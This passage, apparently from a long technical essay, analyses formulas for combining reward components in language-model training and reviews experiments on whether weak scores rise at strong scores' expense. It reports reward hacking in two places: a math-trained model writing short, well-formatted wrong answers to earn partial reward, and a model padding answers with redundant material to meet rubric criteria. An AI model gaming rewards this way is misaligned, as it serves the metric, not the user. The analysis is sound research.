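Because the method rescales all rewards across the batch, these small numbers would matter less if SoftMin treated failures the same way. But SoftMin limits how much a high score can raise the reward, not how much a low score can lower it. Suppose sixteen responses differ on only one of five criteria. At k = 2, a response that alone passes it scores 0.17 more than the others, while one that alone fails it scores 3.11 less. Under a plain average, the difference is 0.83 in both cases. SoftMin therefore gives a model far more reason to avoid a mistake that its other attempts avoid than to pass a criterion that they fail.

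Power means have a ceiling too when $p$ is negative, which corresponds to ε above 1. If every other score equals $x$ and one grows without limit, that score's term disappears from the sum and the equivalent approaches

$$x\left(\frac{M}{M-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

With five components, the ceiling is 25% above $x$ at ε = 2 and 12% above it at ε = 3. There is no ceiling at ε = 1 or below. On a scale that stops at 1, the differences are smaller. If four scores are 0.5 and the fifth rises from 0.5 to 1, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.60, the geometric mean to 0.57 and the harmonic mean to 0.56, while the minimum stays at 0.50.

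The ceiling also prevents compensation. Fleurbaey and Zambrano prove that a formula adding up a separate value for each person can protect someone from losing everything only if the value of a rising income has a ceiling. The same holds for reward components, but the protection weakens when several components score very high at once. At k = 2, one component may lose at most 0.35 if one other rises without limit, and at most 0.55 if two do.

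An experiment in drug design suggests that inequality aversion can raise overall achievement as well as evenness. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to improve molecules' weak properties while preserving the satisfactory ones. With an arithmetic mean, 24.2% of attempts succeeded and relative improvement in the weak properties measured 21.5. With a geometric mean, these figures were 39.7% and 108.4.

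The researchers then passed each score through a curve that flattens beyond its target, so exceeding the target added little reward. Success rose to 48.9%, but relative improvement fell to 96.1, as we would expect if training no longer pushed the model past its targets. However, when they used a smooth minimum on normalized scores, the same change raised success from 37.3% to 47.0% and relative improvement from 104.2 to 110.4. The flattening is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the earlier fall in relative improvement.

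### Ties, weak Pareto optimality and leximin

A response is Pareto optimal if no other available response is better on one component and at least as good on all the rest. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no other available response is better on every component. Suppose a model can choose between two responses that both score 0.2 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.7 for safety and the other scores 1.0. Both are weakly Pareto optimal, but only the safer one is Pareto optimal.

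The minimum gives both responses 0.2. Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization*, prove that maximizing a minimum guarantees only a weakly Pareto optimal result. Maximizing a strictly monotone formula, which rises whenever any component does, guarantees a Pareto optimal one. The minimum rewards neither lowering safety nor maintaining it, so chance or a preference for shorter answers could erode safety without lowering the score.

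The geometric mean is strictly monotone only while every score is positive. As Lampariello and colleagues point out, a product of this kind is zero whenever any component is zero. A response that passes four of five checks then gets the same reward as one that fails them all.

SoftMin is strictly monotone for all scores, so its exact maximum is always Pareto optimal. But training takes small steps on noisy samples and may never reach that maximum. When one of five components is three standard deviations ahead of the others at k = 2, SoftMin's slope in that component is 0.0006, compared with 0.2 for a plain average. An incentive that weak may not differ much from none in practice.

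A rule called leximin breaks the minimum's ties. Sen (1974) describes it for people. It compares the worst-off in two distributions and, if they are equally well off, compares the second worst-off, and so on. Applied to components, leximin ranks 0.2 and 1.0 above 0.2 and 0.7. Sakamoto (2020) reports that a ranking has to be either leximin or a weak form of utilitarianism if it counts every individual gain as an improvement, treats people alike, doesn't depend on people whom a choice doesn't affect and meets a minimal requirement for equity. Dropping the condition about unaffected people allows other rankings, including ones that weight people by their rank, as the Gini form does.

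However, leximin differs from the minimum only when the lowest scores tie, so it still ranks three scores of 0.51 above scores of 0.50, 1.0 and 1.0. When scores vary continuously, exact ties are rare and leximin behaves almost exactly like the minimum. When every criterion is pass-or-fail, leximin ranks responses by how many criteria they pass, as an unweighted sum does.

Leximin is also awkward to optimize. No continuous formula can represent it, although a developer could rank the responses in a group by leximin and reward each according to its rank. Standard algorithms work in stages, solving one or more problems at each. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) shows that existing methods may fail when the solution at each stage is only approximate, which is a concern for reinforcement learning because its solutions are very approximate.

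### How much may a weak score cost?

Often a model can improve its weakest component only at the expense of its strongest. The slopes of the aggregator then determine how much of the strong score is worth giving up. A power mean's slope in a score $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\varepsilon}$, so the acceptable price of one point on the weak component, in points on the strong one, is

$$\left(\frac{x_{\text{strong}}}{x_{\text{weak}}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

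For scores of 0.9 and 0.3 at ε = 2, the price is 3², or 9. SoftMin's slope is proportional to $e^{-kz}$, which makes the price

$$e^{k\,(z_{\text{strong}} - z_{\text{weak}})}$$

With normalized scores and k = 2, this is about 7 for a gap of one standard deviation, 55 for two and 403 for three.

The table compares the formulas for raw scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The last column gives the equally distributed equivalent.

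| Aggregator | Acceptable price of one weak point | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (ε = 1) | 3 | 0.52 |
| Harmonic mean (ε = 2) | 9 | 0.45 |
| Gini form | 3 | 0.45 |
| SoftMin, k = 2 | 3.3 | 0.51 |
| SoftMin, k = 5 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | No limit | 0.30 |

The harmonic mean and the Gini form give the same equally distributed equivalent here, but they trade one component against another at very different rates. The harmonic mean would therefore reward far more wasteful trades, in which a large loss on the high score brings only a small gain on the low one.

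These trade-off rates apply to very small changes and fall as the gap between the scores closes. Under the harmonic mean, raising the weak score from 0.3 to 0.4 justifies cutting the strong one from 0.9 to as low as about 0.51, a loss of 3.9 points for each point gained. That is still a poor trade judged by the simple average, which falls from 0.60 to 0.46. Fleurbaey and Zambrano warn that people who choose ε often confuse the rate for a tiny transfer with the rate for a large one.

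Economists usually explain these prices with a thought experiment by Arthur Okun, which Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, connect to Atkinson's formula. Okun imagined one family with an income of $45,000 and four with $5,000 each. A tax takes $4,000 from the rich family, but the money travels to the poor families in a leaky bucket. How much may leak out before the transfer is no longer worthwhile? For small transfers, the largest acceptable leak $b$ satisfies

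$$\left(\frac{\text{rich}}{\text{poor}}\right)^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{1-b}$$

Treating one weak point as worth 9 strong points therefore means accepting a leak of 89%. Okun would accept 60% in his own example, which implies an ε of about 0.43. With that value, a weak point in the table would be worth only 1.6 strong points.

Surveys can give conflicting estimates of ε. Gaspar and colleagues describe one in which fewer than 30% of Finnish adults supported a transfer from the richest tenth to the poorest tenth if half the money would be lost in the process, which suggests a typical ε below 0.5. But when the same people chose between hypothetical income distributions, their answers implied a typical ε of 3 or more.

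### Hard, impossible and noisy components

In Okun's example, money leaks because of administrative costs and because taxes weaken the incentive to work. In training, the leak depends on how hard it is for the model to turn strength on one component into strength on another. Imagine that a model divides a fixed amount of effort between two components, and that a unit of effort produces a score of 1 on the easy one but only 1/9 on the hard one. If $a_i$ is the score that a unit of effort produces on component $i$, the power mean is highest when the effort spent on each component is proportional to

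$$a_i^{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$$

| Inequality aversion | Effort spent on the hard component | Easy score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| ε = 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| ε = 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Minimum | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At ε = 1, difficulty does not affect how the model divides its effort. Above 1, the model puts more effort into harder components. Moving from ε = 1 to the minimum raises the hard component's score by 0.04 and lowers the easy component's by 0.40. A real model has no fixed amount of effort and can often improve on both components, so this example applies only once it can no longer easily do so.

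If a component can't be improved, aggregating raw scores can stop the model from learning. Suppose every response to a prompt scores 0.1 on one component and higher on the rest. The minimum is then 0.1 for every response, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Normalizing each component first avoids this, because the tied component then scores zero and is no longer the weakest by default. The tied component still limits the combined reward. At k = 2, if one of five components is stuck at zero, SoftMin can't exceed 0.80, however high the other four score.

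Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose a faulty judge gives one of five components a random score. A response scores one standard deviation above average on the other four and one below on the random one. Its plain average is 0.6, but SoftMin at k = 2 gives it −0.23, which is lower than the zero it gives a response that is average on all five. Training would then discourage a good response because of a meaningless score. Montero and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though the minimum was more vulnerable to it than SoftMin in their test with corrupted labels.

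### Should each answer be even, or the model as a whole?

All these formulas measure evenness within a single response. Suppose a model scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth on one prompt, and 0.4 and 1 on another. It averages 0.7 on both components, so it is even overall. But each response has a variance of 0.09, so a variance penalty with β = 1 gives it 0.61. A model that scores 0.65 on both components for both prompts gets 0.65 and ranks higher, despite its lower averages. Monotone formulas can also rank the first model lower. SoftMin at k = 2 gives it about 0.61, and the harmonic mean gives it 0.57.

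This may be a mistake if the prompts call for different things. A proof needs accuracy more than warmth, and a letter of condolence needs the reverse, so the lopsided model may have answered both well. But if each prompt comes from a patient who needs accurate advice explained kindly, an accurate reply to one patient doesn't help another who received a kind but less accurate one.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who study agents with several rewards, distinguish these cases by when a formula $u$ combines the scores:

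$$\text{Expected scalarized returns: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{z})] \qquad \text{Scalarized expected returns: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{z}])$$

Expected scalarized returns combine the components of each outcome and then average the results, as training with SoftMin does. Scalarized expected returns average each component over many outcomes and then combine the averages, which would give the lopsided model 0.7. The two agree if $u$ is a weighted sum. Otherwise, as *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) explains, people with the same $u$ can prefer different policies depending on which criterion they use. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that scalarized expected returns typically promote balance among the component averages. For every inequality-averse formula in the table above, requiring balance within each response is at least as strict as requiring it on average.

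Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, suggest asking whether the benefit comes from one outcome or from many. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average speed and power use, whereas a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about the actual result. A formula can also combine the rewards at each step within an outcome, which suits harms that happen instantly, such as a collision.

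They argue that one problem can involve several timescales, and give the example of three workers who share tasks involving toxic substances. The most toxic task would give the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 a day, and the others 28 and 56. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker does the task every day, nobody's typical daily dose exceeds 25, but that worker's monthly dose reaches 525. Sharing the task lowers that total but puts somebody above 25 on some days. A similar conflict can arise with a language model, because one dangerous answer can do harm by itself, while a slightly dull style may matter only if it persists.

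Welfare economists have the same disagreement about people who face risk. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, discusses an example by the economist Peter Diamond in which a prize worth 4 can either go to Ann or be decided by a coin toss between Ann and Bob. Ex ante egalitarians compare people's expected outcomes and prefer the coin toss, because it gives each person an expected 2. Ex post egalitarians compare what people end up with and see no difference, because one person gets 4 and the other gets nothing either way. If we treat components as people and prompts as coin tosses, the lopsided model's component scores are equal in expectation (ex ante) but unequal on each prompt (ex post).

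Fleurbaey finds fault with both views. Suppose climate change is certain to harm either the tropics or the far north and south, and to benefit the other, so that the distribution will be much worse either way. Under ex ante egalitarianism, the change still counts as harmless if nobody's expected outcome falls. Judging evenness by average scores has the same weakness, because a model could look balanced even if every answer had a serious defect.

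The usual ex post method has a different fault, which is that it penalizes risk even when everyone shares it equally. It adds up a curved function of each person's outcome, such as the logarithm, and then averages over the possible states of the world. For example, suppose a model's answers to a prompt score 0.9 on both components half the time and 0.3 on both the other half, so that every answer is perfectly even. A reward that adds logarithms would rank this model below one that always scores 0.55 on both, although the first averages 0.60. That would discourage risky attempts for reasons unrelated to balance between components.

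Fleurbaey proposes averaging the equally distributed equivalents instead. When an answer scores the same on every component, its equivalent is that score, so the bolder model gets 0.60 and ranks higher. SoftMin and power means already produce equally distributed equivalents, but a sum of logarithms or a plain product does not.

Average component scores don't show which kind of evenness a model has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* compares two populations. In the first, Ann has 1 unit of each of two goods and Bob has 2 of each. In the second, Ann has 1 and 2, and Bob has 2 and 1. The average of each good is 1.5 in both populations. But if we score each person only by their lower amount, the average score is 1.5 in the first population and 1 in the second. With two prompts in place of Ann and Bob, a developer who looked only at component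 averages would miss this difference.

The same caution applies to the medical experiments of Montero and colleagues. After training with a plain average, communication scored about three to four times as high as completeness on HealthBench, but they say they haven't shown a response-by-response link between this imbalance and the spread of scores during training.

A developer who only needs the components to be even on average can apply the aggregator to the model's average scores and use its slopes as weights for every response. With SoftMin at k = 2, averages of 0.7 and 0.7 give equal weights, so the lopsided answers incur no penalty. If the averages drift to 0.9 and 0.5, the weights become 0.31 and 0.69, and training shifts towards the weaker component. Each response still gets a weighted sum, so a strong score can again make up for a failure within the same answer. The averages must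 come from raw scores, because group normalization sets every component's average to zero.

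## What happened to the strong scores when language models were trained this way?

In most published experiments, weak scores rose and strong ones stayed about the same. In a few, most clearly in mathematics, a strong score fell by many points while a weak one rose, which is an exchange. No study has clearly shown strict levelling down in a language model, where a strong score falls and nothing else improves. But no study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested for it directly, and it could be missed in the averages that researchers usually publish. If a penalty made a model less safe on half its prompts and more helpful on the other half, with no other changes, average safety would fall and average helpfulness would rise, which would look like an exchange.

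The classification also depends on what the trained model is compared with. Comparing it with its untrained starting point shows whether training lowered a score, while comparing it with a model trained on a plain sum or average shows what the balancing method changed. A score can rise during training and still end up lower than it would have with a plain sum.

### What each method makes more even

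The methods in these experiments even out different things. SoftMin and the variance penalty, which Montero and colleagues tested under the name RVPO, compare the component scores within each response.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which compares the model's average scores over recent training steps and shifts weight towards components that lag behind. Every response at a given step gets the same weights, so a strong score can still make up for a weak one in the same response.

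Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), from *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026), gives each component equal influence on the reward but doesn't penalize gaps between component scores.

Of these, only the variance penalty can give a response a higher reward for scoring lower on one component. AMRP's weights are always positive, so at any given step a lower score means a lower reward. A strong component's score can still fall under AMRP, because its weight shrinks and improving other components raises the reward more.

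### SoftMin and the variance penalty on medical questions

Montero and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria. GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or not met. Training ran for 300 steps, with 96 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The researchers tested the model on all 5,000 HealthBench questions every 50 steps. The figures in the table are averages of five training runs and come from the paper's October 2026 revision.

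| Training reward | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| SoftMin, k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
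| One overall rating from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

(An earlier abstract by Montero and colleagues gave 0.261 for SoftMin and 0.215 for the plain average at 14B, nearly the same gap.)

SoftMin beats the plain average by 0.002, 0.022 and 0.047 at the best checkpoint for the three model sizes, and by 0.043, 0.130 and 0.175 at the end of training, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a late collapse. At 14B, the plain average finished at 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.084, which is what one run at 0.21 and four at zero would give. The final scores therefore depend heavily on how many runs collapsed.

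The variance penalty matched SoftMin at 7B but ended at 0.023 at 3B, well below the plain average. Montero and colleagues chose both β and k at 7B and used the same values for the other sizes, so the penalty should look best at 7B. We would expect the collapse at 3B if the penalty had rewarded the model for lowering its strong scores. But the plain average also collapsed, at 7B and 14B, and it can't reward lower scores. The paper doesn't report component scores for the collapsed models, so the cause is unclear.

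Testing different values of k didn't show how much inequality aversion is too much. These were single runs at 7B:

| k, held constant | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |

Neither column shows a steady trend. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues picked the better schedule, and its final score then averaged 0.152 over five runs. Scores often drop like this after someone picks the best of several noisy results.

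A method that does not penalize unevenness also did well. Normalization cancels the rubrics' importance weights, so Montero and colleagues tried applying them after normalizing. In a single 7B run, the plain average then scored 0.213 at both its best and final checkpoints, compared with 0.230 and 0.204 for SoftMin. Weighting the criteria by importance may therefore provide some of SoftMin's benefit.

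### Which medical scores went down?

HealthBench also grades answers on five qualities. After training with the plain average, completeness scored far lower than communication (12.3% against 43.1% at 7B). In a single-run comparison, SoftMin raised the average scores for completeness, accuracy and context awareness but lowered those for communication quality and instruction following, and the overall score was higher.

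This comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that communication fell below where it started. The components that the models trained on were also criteria written for each prompt, not the five qualities. And a more complete answer is often harder to read, so communication might have suffered under any method that improved completeness.

In tool calling, the strong score held up. The two components were correctness and format, as in the GDPO experiments. With both SoftMin and the variance penalty, the 1.5B model got better at the format while its correctness kept pace, so this counts as a weak score raised. On a public test, accuracy differed little between methods:

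| Model | Plain average | SoftMin, k = 1 | Variance penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| 3B | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |

These are averages of five runs, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.4 points. The variance penalty was also less risky in this setting than in the medical one. With two components and groups of four, the only response to get the format right still earns more reward for it, unless its correctness is more than 0.42 standard deviations below the group's average. In the earlier example with five criteria and sixteen responses, the only response to meet a criterion lost reward for it even when its other scores were average.

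The science experiments are less informative. Montero and colleagues trained each model once and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The 14B models finished at 37.4% with the plain average, 38.4% with SoftMin and 35.9% with the variance penalty. SoftMin and the variance penalty each differed from the plain average by only two or three questions, so the test could have detected only a large loss of scientific accuracy.

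### SoftMin does not find the model's weakest skill

The test with faulty labels also showed how SoftMin behaves when no labels are faulty. Montero and colleagues chose the criterion consistently weakest in 3B training and measured how much weight each formula gave it, relative to an equal share.

| Labels for the weakest criterion | SoftMin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter flipped at random | 1.12 | 1.70 |
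| A quarter of passes marked as failures | 1.06 | 1.17 |

With correct labels, SoftMin gave the weakest criterion an almost exactly equal share of the weight, and the minimum gave it slightly less. Normalization probably explains this. If fifteen of sixteen responses fail a criterion, each failure scores only −0.26, which is rarely the lowest score in a response. Randomly flipping labels brings the pass rate closer to half, where each failure scores about −1 and is the lowest more often. SoftMin therefore gave more extra weight to noise in this criterion than to the model's weakness on it. A developer who wants to improve what the model is generally worst at needs a method that uses raw averages.

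### A large exchange in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with three reward components, each between 0 and 1: a correct answer, the required format, and a length within the limit. They first used GRPO with equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97, while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn two of the three available points. Once such answers filled most groups, the model had few correct ones to learn from.

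AMRP counters this by recalculating the weights as training proceeds. With the settings used for mathematics, the weight of component $i$ is proportional to

$$\text{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\times\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\times\text{softplus}(-5\Delta_i)$$

where $\text{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$ is always positive and increases with $x$. Here $\mu_i$ is the component's running average, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages, $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the component's scores across responses, and $\Delta_i$ is its latest change. A component gets more weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. If accuracy averages 0.4, format and length both average 0.95, and none of them is changing, the weights are about 2.5 for accuracy and 0.24 for each of the others.

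The table shows results averaged over three sets of test problems. DRBO is an earlier method that also adjusts weights during training. This version favours the components improving fastest.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP raised all three scores above those of the untrained model. Equal weights had raised format by 69 points but lowered accuracy by 18, which was a poor tradeoff. Compared with equal weights, however, AMRP gained accuracy but lost format.

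The gap between format and accuracy was 56.8 points with equal weights and 9.5 with AMRP, so it narrowed by 47.4 points. Of that, 24.2 points (51%) came from the fall in format and 23.2 (49%) from the rise in accuracy. A report that gave only the narrower gap would make this look like pure improvement. The split varies greatly with the difficulty of the problems:

| Test set | Accuracy gained | Format lost | Share of the narrowing due to format's fall |
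|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 14.6 | 3.4 | 19% |
| AMC | 29.8 | 18.4 | 38% |
| AIME | 25.2 | 50.7 | 67% |

On MATH-500, the easiest set, the model gained about four points of accuracy for each point of format it lost. On AIME, the hardest, it lost two points of format for each point of accuracy gained. (AIME has only 30 distinct problems, and each method had one training run.)

### Did the drive for evenness lower the format score?

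This training probably did not cause the loss directly. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the limit of 3,000 tokens per answer. Hard problems need longer reasoning, so the model more often ran out of space before writing the closing tag that the format requires. The length score fell by almost the same amount as the format score, which is what we would expect if the same long answers failed on both.

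Their other experiments support this explanation. Removing the factor that favours lagging components lowered format to 66.1, compared with the full method. Doubling its strength raised format slightly, to 72.9. If pressure towards evenness had been pulling format down, both changes should have had the opposite effect.

Even so, some of the gain in accuracy was possible without losing format. DRBO achieved 59% of AMRP's accuracy improvement over equal weights with no loss of format, although its accuracy was still below the untrained model's. AMRP's accuracy was 9.6 points higher than DRBO's, but its format score was 25.4 points lower. Format also fell by more than accuracy rose when AMRP started from GDPO, which had avoided the worst of the collapse. Accuracy rose from 52.5 to 57.2 and format fell from 86.2 to 66.4, so the drop in format accounted for 81% of the narrowing of the gap between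 the two scores.

Whether AMRP's overall exchange was worthwhile depends on which formula from welfare economics is used. When AMRP replaces equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the model's average scores drops from 75.4 to 66.8 and the geometric mean drops from 69.3 to 66.6, but the harmonic mean rises from 62.7 to 66.5. Most users would still prefer AMRP's model, because a well-formatted wrong answer is useless to them. But that is a reason to give accuracy more weight, and it would apply even if the scores had become less even.

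In Yuan and colleagues' other experiments, the strong scores lost little or nothing:

| Model and task | Weaker score | Stronger score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, mathematics | Accuracy: 15.9 → 18.6 | Format: 97.8 → 97.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, answers with citations | Correctness: 38.4 → 43.7 | Citations: 63.7 → 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers with citations | Correctness: 37.4 → 65.7 | Citations: 81.0 → 85.4 |

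These results again compare AMRP with equal weights, with one run each. In open-ended conversation, helpfulness, correctness and coherence were all slightly higher with AMRP for both models tested. Scores for those three qualities tend to rise and fall together, so there was little trade-off between them.

### Giving less weight to what the model already does well

A simpler way to help weak components is to reduce the weight of any component that is close to its maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each component and then multiplies its usual weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the model's average score on that component, as a share of the possible range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

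This can reverse the treatment of a response. Suppose a response scores 1.5 standard deviations above its group on format and 0.5 below it on correctness. With equal weights, the total is positive, so training encourages the response. Now suppose the model averages 0.9 on format and 0.4 on correctness. Wang and colleagues show that the total changes sign at

$$\gamma^\star = \frac{\ln(1.5/0.5)}{\ln(0.6/0.1)} \approx 0.61$$

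Training discourages the response when γ is above this value. At γ = 0.75, which they used in some experiments, the total is −0.07. They acknowledge that nothing in the method requires the model to preserve what it has already learned.

Models usually became slightly more accurate but slightly worse at keeping to the length limit. Compared with GDPO, accuracy in mathematics rose in 12 of 15 comparisons, while the share of answers over the limit was higher in 10, though it never exceeded 1.7%. A larger γ made this trade-off less favourable. In a separate experiment that rewarded short reasoning, raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased correctness by 0.007 and reduced the length score by 0.024.

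The programming results come closest to levelling down. The weaker component was the share of tests a program passes, and the stronger one was whether it runs without errors.

| Test set | Tests passed | Programs with errors | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 19.2% → 20.6% | 15.5% → 15.5% | Weak score raised |
| APPS | 53.2% → 53.8% | 8.5% → 9.9% | Exchange |
| Codeforces | 10.6% → 12.9% | 8.6% → 9.0% | Exchange |
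| TACO | Lower | Higher | Worse on both |

On TACO, both the strong and weak scores fell, which fits the definition of strict levelling down. But all four rows come from the same trained model, which passed more tests on the other three sets. The method also never rewards a program for failing to run. The declines are therefore more likely due to a small side effect or chance than to an incentive to do worse.

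*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to measuring directly what happens to strong criteria. Its method also reduces the weight of criteria that the model already meets, but it estimates how well the model meets them separately for each prompt, using the group's best responses. The researchers classed criteria as hard if the untrained model scored below 5 out of 10 on them and easy if it scored above 8.5, then compared models trained with fixed and adjusted weights. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the average score on hard criteria was 5.24 with fixed weights and 5.71 with adjusted weights, while the average on easy criteria was 9.51 with fixed weights and 9.50 with adjusted weights.

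The table gives the share of responses that passed a set threshold on each kind of criterion.

| Model and prompts | Hard criteria | Easy criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 39.2% → 47.4% | 88.6% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 35.9% → 42.6% | 87.9% → 87.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 29.4% → 34.5% | 88.1% → 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 39.0% → 49.4% | 89.3% → 90.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 41.6% → 49.2% | 88.4% → 89.0% |
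| Qwen3-30B, science | 38.4% → 47.5% | 88.7% → 89.2% |

The hard criteria improved by 5 to 10 points in every case. The easy ones lost less than half a point on general prompts and gained slightly on scientific ones. The weak scores therefore rose with almost no loss in the strong ones, at least on average. However, the method compares a whole group of responses, so the result doesn't show that penalizing unevenness within a single response would be equally harmless.

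Huang and colleagues also tested a reward based on each response's lowest criterion, and it did worse than equal weights in all 18 comparisons. On HealthBench, the loss was about one point or less. On AlpacaEval, where a judge chooses between whole answers to everyday requests, it reached 13 points, and the 30B model scored below its untrained version (61.1 against 63.4). Focusing strongly on the weakest criterion seems to do more harm when people want a good answer overall than when they have a checklist of requirements. But the researchers didn't report criterion scores for these models, so we can't tell whether the ratings fell because strong scores did.

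### Equal influence without a penalty for gaps

FRDA helps separate two possible sources of benefit: giving each component equal influence and penalizing unevenness. If equal influence is enough to prevent neglect, a developer may not need the penalty.

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics and sorted the criteria for conversation into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. When the reward was the usual weighted sum of the criteria, the total rubric score kept rising, but communication style stopped improving and scores for conciseness fell steadily. The model was listing redundant material to meet more criteria. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the total, so the model gave up performance on the others to score higher on these.

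FRDA is essentially GDPO applied to these dimensions, so it normalizes each one before averaging. The table compares average results over the last third of training, when models usually start to exploit a rubric.

| Test | Weighted sum | FRDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 67.4 | 72.5 | 5.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 83.2 | 3.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 49.7 | 9.0 |
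| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.7 | 1.9 |

The gain was smallest in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. Xia and colleagues also tracked the part of each dimension's score that the other dimensions couldn't predict. Under FRDA, the dimensions that had been falling fell less, and those that had been rising rose less. The total rubric score was almost the same as before, which also suggests that some dimensions gained less so that others could lose less. The strong dimensions made less progress than under the weighted sum, but they didn't necessarily decline.

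Normalization was essential. When Xia and colleagues took a plain average of the raw dimension scores, late results on Arena-Hard dropped to 64.8, which is 2.7 points below the result with the original weighted sum. The plain average had replaced one imbalance with another, because dimensions with widely spread scores now dominated.

Equalizing influence in the wrong way can also make the reward less accurate. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used the true labels to rescale every criterion so that the difference between the judge's average scores for success and failure was the same for each. The share of response groups that the reward ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

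This happens because rescaling also magnifies noise. Suppose the gap between good and bad responses is 20 points on one criterion and 5 on another, and both have random errors of about 5 points. Dividing each criterion's scores by its own gap leaves errors of about 0.25 on the first and 1 on the second, so the less reliable criterion adds more noise to the total. FRDA divides by the whole spread of the scores, which includes the noise, so it never magnifies an unreliable criterion this much.

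The same study proposes Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), which limits extreme scores instead. For each group of responses, it finds the typical low score and the typical high score across all criteria and moves any score outside that range to the nearest limit. Exact ranking accuracy rose to 77.2%. On writing tasks, with three runs per method, the model scored 43.3 on a 100-point scale before training, 45.8 after training with a plain average of raw scores, and 52.2 after training with clipping. Clipping never rewards a lower score, but it gives no extra reward for improvement above the upper limit. The study didn't report what happened to the criteria that had reached that limit.

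### The missing test

A direct test would train one copy of a model with the variance penalty and another with a plain average, and compare their raw component scores on the same prompts. Levelling down would show up as responses whose strong scores fell while their weak scores did not rise. It should be most common at high values of β and on criteria that few responses pass. Montero and colleagues trained models with both formulas, but they published only overall scores and a few averages by quality.

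The closest report of levelling down comes from games played by several artificial agents, not from language models. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compared training settings by Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' earnings and so favours equal ones. This measure worked well in one game, where the agents trained under the selected settings collected 1,353 apples instead of 1,405, a loss of 4%, and shared them much more evenly. In another game, where agents harvest a common resource, the selected settings made the agents equal by cutting their production to the level of agents trained with no social preferences. The paper calls this the measure's failure mode. Even here, some of the poorest agents must have gained a little while the others lost a lot, because Nash welfare would never favour an outcome in which every agent earned less.

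## Has penalizing gaps between groups lowered the better-off group?

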